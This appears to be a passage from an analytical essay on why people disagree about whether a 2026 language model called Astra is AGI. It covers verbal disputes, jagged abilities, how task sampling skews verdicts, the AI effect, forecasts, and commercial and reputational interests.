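The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. William James described an example in 1907. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk also moves, always keeping the trunk between them. James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on the meaning of "go round", because the man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel but never gets behind it. People can argue about the answer while agreeing on where the man and the squirrel were at every moment.

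Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that the two sides still disagree about. That sentence must be part of the original dispute, which roughly means that settling it either way would bring reasonable people to agree on the original question. If such a sentence exists, the dispute was about more than words. In a murder trial, the two sides can still disagree about who held the knife after the word "murderer" is banned. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may find nothing else about Pluto to disagree on once they give up the word "planet".

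When people define a word differently, Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own number. For Astra, three of the definitions already discussed could replace the word "AGI":

- **AGI₁:** outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter)
- **AGI₂:** can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can (ARC Prize)
- **AGI₃:** can attempt almost any task that someone describes to it (close to Agüera y Arcas's view)

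Hardly anyone would deny that Astra is AGI₃ if the tasks are ones people do at a computer. For AGI₂, Brockman and ARC Prize can accept the same scores on the foundation's games. The remaining question is whether Astra would learn open-ended tasks as efficiently as it learned the games, which is a question of fact that can't be settled by scores on the games.

AGI₁ also raises a question of fact. OpenAI announced the "AGI era" without reporting a result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work, according to an October 2026 report in EconoTimes. Such a result would bear directly on the definition in OpenAI's charter.

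Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it. Toby Walsh predicts that Astra will fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. His prediction contains none of the banned words, and anyone can test it. But Brockman could accept it and still speak of an AGI era, in which case the two never disagreed about it. Marcus expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. That is probably closer to the real disagreement, because someone who used Astra for such work every day and found few problems would have good reason to side with Brockman.

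Some of the remaining disagreement is about values. According to Information Age, Rebecca Johnson objected that OpenAI's charter favours economic productivity over care, ethical judgement and democratic reasoning. She and OpenAI could agree on every test result and still disagree about what developers should aim for.

The same method also shows when people only seem to agree. Jensen Huang and Agüera y Arcas have both said that AGI is here, but they were making different claims. Agüera y Arcas meant a breadth of ability that language models had years ago, while Huang had earlier defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company.

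Chalmers acknowledges a limit to the method. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it would leave people unable to state their moral disagreements, but those disagreements would still be real. Tim Maudlin might say the same about "intelligence". He and the professors in Nature can agree on what a language model does and on much of how it works, but he denies that behaviour makes anything intelligent. Chalmers thinks such exceptions are rare and involve only very basic concepts. If "intelligence" isn't one of those concepts, much of Maudlin's dispute with the professors is about words.

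Even a verbal dispute can matter when something depends on the word. Chalmers gives contracts as an example, and OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft depended on the word "AGI" in this way until April 2026. He also mentions words like "torture", which change people's attitudes to whatever they describe. "AGI" probably has some of this effect on investors and voters, so people have a reason to argue over the word even when they agree about the model.

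### Jagged abilities

Questions of fact about language models are hard to settle from experience, because the models' strengths and weaknesses don't follow a human pattern. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell describes a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details like this to simple word problems, and in 2025 all the models they tested did substantially worse.

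Mitchell points out that in people, one skill often predicts similar skills. Anyone who wins a medal at a mathematical olympiad can count kiwis, so people naturally assume that a model with an olympiad medal can too. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, popularised the term "jagged frontier" to describe how a model can do one task but not another that seems equally hard to a person.

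Newer models may no longer get the kiwi problem wrong, but their abilities are still uneven. The models of late 2026 prove famous conjectures, yet METR's staff found none of the AI tests that these models designed useful.

Observers can also reach different conclusions from the same answers. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell describes how her group gave o3 and two other reasoning models simple puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, asking for both the finished grid and the rule behind it. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The other rules either didn't fit the examples or fitted them without capturing the idea behind the puzzle. A researcher who marked only the grids would think better of the models than one who also read the rules. Reading the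 rules is more informative, though a model might solve a puzzle properly and describe its method badly, as people sometimes do.

### How different samples lead to opposite verdicts

Suppose a system scores 95 out of 100 at programming and 30 at running long projects, while a typical professional scores 60 and 70. An observer tries both kinds of task, and a share $w$ of them is programming. The system does better on average when

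$$95w+30(1-w)>60w+70(1-w)$$

which means when $w$ is more than about 53%. A programmer whose tasks are 90% programming sees the system beat the professional by 88.5 to 61. A manager whose tasks are 20% programming sees it lose by 43 to 68. Both report their experience accurately, and neither needs to be biased or to define "human-level" differently.

Whether Astra looked like progress when it came out also depended on which index a reader consulted. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) contrasts two organisations that each combine many tests into one score. Epoch AI, which draws on more than 50 benchmarks, ranked Astra first, while Artificial Analysis put it level with its predecessor and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

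People also choose tasks in order to find successes or failures. If a system gets 99% of everyday tasks right and a critic tries 300 independent ones, the chance of finding at least one failure is

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%$$

Walsh therefore probably won't have to eat his hat, even if Astra is very reliable. An enthusiast who tries 300 tasks can just as easily publish the five most impressive results. To learn how often the system fails, readers need to know how many tasks each person tried and how they chose them.

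### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the assumption, common in discussions of AI, that systems climb a single scale from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are an enormous number of possible goals and environments, and no uniquely correct way to list or weight them, so equally plausible formulas could give the same system very different intelligence scores.

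Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make. Image classifiers can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Experiments later showed that the classifiers were responding consistently to patterns people can't see, although critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs had learned nothing about the objects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They conclude that bizarre failures on a few tasks don't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that an excellent score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that it has broad abilities.

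This is a good argument against judging a system by one failure, but strange errors still matter to users. An employer knows roughly which mistakes a tired accountant will make and can check for them, but it is harder to check for errors no accountant would make.

Some comparisons hold even if we reject a single scale. If one system is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, it ranks at least as high however the tasks are weighted. Current models outperform GPT-4 at nearly everything, so they come close to meeting this condition. Models and people each do better at some tasks, so either can come out ahead depending on the weights. This helps explain why claims of progress over earlier models cause less argument than claims of human-level ability. It also fits David Krakauer's finding that one number captures most of the differences between models on five benchmarks.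 A single scale can work fairly well for comparing models with one another and still be a poor way to compare them with people.

### The AI effect

When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, the game suddenly became less important in discussions of intelligence, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. AlphaGo beat human players at Go, a more complex game, between 2015 and 2017. The AI effect is the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once machines can do it. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, reportedly joked that "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter attributes the habit to a wish to keep humans distinct.

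Some of this revision is reasonable. Before computers, everyone who played superb chess could also do many other things, so skill at chess looked like evidence of general ability. Deep Blue played superb chess but could do nothing else. People who stopped using chess as a test of intelligence had learned that the game needs less general ability than they had thought.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, explain why people misjudged the difficulty of chess. Evolution made humans good at what they needed to survive, such as walking and seeing, so these tasks feel easy even though they are hard to program. Chess feels hard because survival never depended on it, yet it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that beats Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human player ever.

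This defence works only if the successful system lacks the wider ability that the test was meant to reveal. Deep Blue and AlphaGo clearly lacked it. This is less clear for a language model that passes a law exam, because it can also write a program and explain a poem. Anyone who dismisses the exam should say what the model is missing, as ARC Prize did when it pointed out that its own games are closed and predictable. Critics can also commit themselves in advance, as Marcus did in his bet with Miles Brundage.

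Scientific American quotes a friend of its writer who believes that most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike. They might well have at first, but they would have seen its strengths before its weaknesses, and a month of working with it might have changed their minds. Their first impression isn't necessarily a better standard than the judgement of people who have used these systems for years.

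### Two arguments for dropping the question

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found the evidence of memorisation in GPT-4's programming results, argued in May 2025 that AGI is not a milestone. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), they argue that AGI is not a clear threshold that anyone can act on, and that AI's important effects will depend on its gradual spread through society, not on sudden breakthroughs. They call the idea of AGI as a milestone on the way to transformative AI "seductive but misguided". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

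Programmers using coding agents wrote far more code, but companies released only modestly more software. Declaring AGI on the day a model came out would not have sped up the planning, review and testing that a release also requires.

The best reply is that some effects don't depend on wide adoption. One attacker with a model at OpenAI's Critical level for hacking could do great damage even if most businesses had never used the model. A mathematical proof settles a question as soon as someone finds and checks it. And if AI speeds up research at one AI company, that company's use of it could affect everyone else.

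This reply shows that thresholds for particular abilities can be useful, but not that AGI is a useful milestone. OpenAI restricted Astra because of its hacking ability and did not need to decide whether Astra was AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore be right about AGI even though a sudden increase in a dangerous ability sometimes calls for an immediate response.

Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and their co-authors want to replace general intelligence as the goal. They argue that humans are specialists who can't see their own limitations, so a definition based on human abilities isn't general. They also argue that no system with limited resources could satisfy a definition that covers every possible task, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is best when results are averaged over all possible problems. They expect a system that both predicts how proteins fold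 and folds laundry to do worse at each task than a specialist.

They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. A system with it could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. This resembles Chollet's theory, except that they don't call the result general and don't want to use human performance as the standard.

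Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that an earlier version of the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argues that the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

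That answer is correct, but "general" doesn't ordinarily mean "universal". A general store doesn't sell everything, but it is still more general than a bakery. The no free lunch theorem is also less relevant than it looks, because it averages over all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. Real tasks often share a structure, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several such tasks can help. The mathematical results of 2026 also count against the claim that specialists do better, since a broadly capable language model found the Jacobian counterexample.

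Their proposal would not end the arguments about thresholds either. They object that testing everything a system can do requires an endless list of tasks, but testing how fast it learns also requires someone to choose what it should learn. They do not say which tasks are useful enough to count. ARC Prize already measures something close to speed of learning, and people still disagreed about which harness was fair and whether the games represented the wider world.

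### What surveys and forecasts show

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Their reasons are less clear. Some may have doubted that models would improve much, while others may have expected great improvement but had a demanding definition of AGI. They could also have disagreed about whether training models to reason at length counts as scaling or as a new approach. Respondents who doubted that scaling would yield AGI could still have considered current models a major advance.

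Forecasts of measurable results are easier to score. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

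Many people accused Todd of believing AI companies' hype when he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But even his estimates of what models would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued turned out to be too cautious.

Forecasts for 2025 alone were better. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts in a survey with the results:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
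|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

None of these three forecasts was too high, but only the one for Cybench was far too low. The two findings are compatible because they cover different periods, questions and groups of forecasters.

Todd's results are a reason to take company leaders' forecasts more seriously than their financial interests alone would suggest. But the results cover only 18 months, when progress happened to be fast, and anyone who is always optimistic will look good in such a period. They also concern only the pace of progress, and predicting every test score correctly would not give someone special authority on whether those scores amount to AGI.

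### Money, reputation, access and daily use

Commercial interest is the most obvious explanation for bold claims, but it is probably a better guide to which claims need checking than to which are false. OpenAI sells Astra, and Nvidia sells the chips behind it. But the professors in Nature had no model to sell and made a bolder claim than most companies, while Sam Altman, who does sell models, called AGI an irrelevant marketing term. Commercial interest can also distort a claim more easily when nobody can check it. A company leader risks little by announcing a new era, but one who predicts a benchmark score could be proved wrong in public within a year.

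Critics have interests too, mostly in their reputations. Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter after their thesis that AI is a normal technology and are turning it into a book. LeCun has long promoted the kind of system that he and his co-authors recommend as a route to adaptable intelligence. Marcus has criticised language models for years, but he has also campaigned for AI that builds explicit, symbolic models of the world. When ARC Prize reported that Astra did this, he called it "extraordinarily vindicating". His reputation gave him reasons both to play down Astra and to praise it, and on launch day he did both.

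Marcus also complained that enthusiasts had seen Astra before its release and sceptics had not. He considered this good marketing that often misleads, because early enthusiasm tends to fade. Axios reports that OpenAI did at first restrict access to organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access. Early testers might be impressed because they know more than everyone else, or because the company chose people who were likely to be impressed. ARC Prize is evidence against a simple version of the second explanation, since it tested Astra in time to publish on launch day and still declined to call it AGI.

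Daily use gives people far more experience of a model than a launch-day demonstration, but it also changes which tasks they give it. Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of one kind of task and 40% of another. A new user who tries both equally often sees it succeed 67.5% of the time. After a few months, the user has learned to give it the first kind nine times out of ten, and now sees it succeed 89.5% of the time. The model seems much better, although it hasn't changed. Some of what programmers noticed in the winter of 2025–26 could have come from this kind of learning, but nobody knows how much.

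None of the seven cases includes an experiment that could separate these causes. A researcher could show enthusiasts and sceptics the same random sample of tasks, ask them to predict how often a model would succeed, and then ask whether it had crossed a threshold. If their predictions differed, they would disagree about the facts, and testing the model would show who was right. If they made the same predictions but reached different verdicts, the disagreement would come from how they define the threshold, their values or their loyalties.
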